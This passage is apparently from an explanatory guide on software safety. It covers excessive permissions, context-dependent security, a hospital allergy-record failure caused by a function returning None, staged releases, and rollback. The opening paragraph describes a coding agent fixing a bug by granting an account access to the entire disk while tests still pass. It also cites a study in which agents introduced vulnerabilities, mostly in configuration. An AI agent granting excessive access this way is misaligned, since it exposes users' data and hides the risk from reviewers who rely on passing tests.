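**Excessive permissions.** The website's account might lack permission to read the uploads folder, so downloads fail on the server. An agent could fix this by giving the account access to that folder or to the entire disk, and the tests would pass either way. A test that checks whether something works will almost never fail because a program has too much permission, so only a test that expects access to be refused can reveal the problem. Reviewers also need to look beyond the main code for this kind of mistake, since 32 of the 52 vulnerabilities that agents introduced in Bai and colleagues' study were in configuration.

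### Why safety depends on the whole system

These problems can make each other worse. If the website's account can read only the site's own files, a path traversal bug exposes only those files. If it can read the entire disk, the same bug may expose every other program on the server.

Safety also depends on who can reach the code. `get_upload` is harmless in a script that one employee runs on their own computer, because that person can already open those files. The same function becomes dangerous when a web page lets strangers supply the name. Bai and colleagues found nine cases where the code's security depended on how it would be used, which the task hadn't specified. One example was a setting that let other websites read a program's responses, which may be fine for public data but not for private accounts.

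A function can also cause harm by doing exactly what its tests require. One of the download tests requires `None` for a missing file. Suppose a hospital stores allergy records on the site, and the disk that holds them disconnects. The uploads folder now looks empty, so `get_upload` returns `None` for every patient. If the hospital's program treats a missing file as "no known allergies", a doctor may prescribe a drug that harms a patient.

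Both teams may have met their own standards. The site's tests check that a missing file gives `None`, and the hospital's tests may check that a patient without a file is treated as having no recorded allergies. The combination is dangerous because `None` can mean either that there is no record or that the site couldn't look for one. To find this problem, somebody has to trace the record from the disk to the doctor and ask what happens when each part fails. They could then have the site report an error when the disk is missing, and have the hospital's program display "allergies unknown".

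### Staged release and rollback

Since tests can't rule out every harm, teams also limit how much damage a bad change can do. In a staged release, the new version first handles a small share of the traffic, perhaps 1%, while the old version handles the rest. The team increases the share in steps as long as nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, it rolls back, returning all the traffic to the old version.

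Suppose the site serves a million downloads a day and a new fault breaks one in 1,000. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day. A 1% release would cause about ten, which is enough for an attentive team to notice. If the fault breaks only one download in a million, the 1% release has about a 1% chance of triggering it on the first day. The team would probably see nothing and continue to a full release, after which about one download a day would fail. Staged release therefore catches common faults well but needs much more time or traffic to catch rare ones.

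A gradual release works only if somebody measures the right thing. A server would record the theft of `settings.py` as a successful download, so the error rate would not rise. One remedy is to leave a fake password file outside the uploads folder and raise an alarm whenever anything reads it. Load problems may not appear until the new version handles most of the traffic. An attacker may also wait until the release is complete, or discover the fault only months later.

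Rolling back stops further harm but doesn't undo what has already happened. If someone has copied the database password, the team has to change it. Restoring a backup may bring back deleted files, but not files uploaded since the backup was made. After a migration, the old version of the program may be unable to read the new data. Teams can avoid this by splitting the migration into steps. For example, to make searches ignore capital letters, they could store a lower-case copy of each name next to the original, release code that searches the copy, and keep the original names until they are sure they won't need to roll back.
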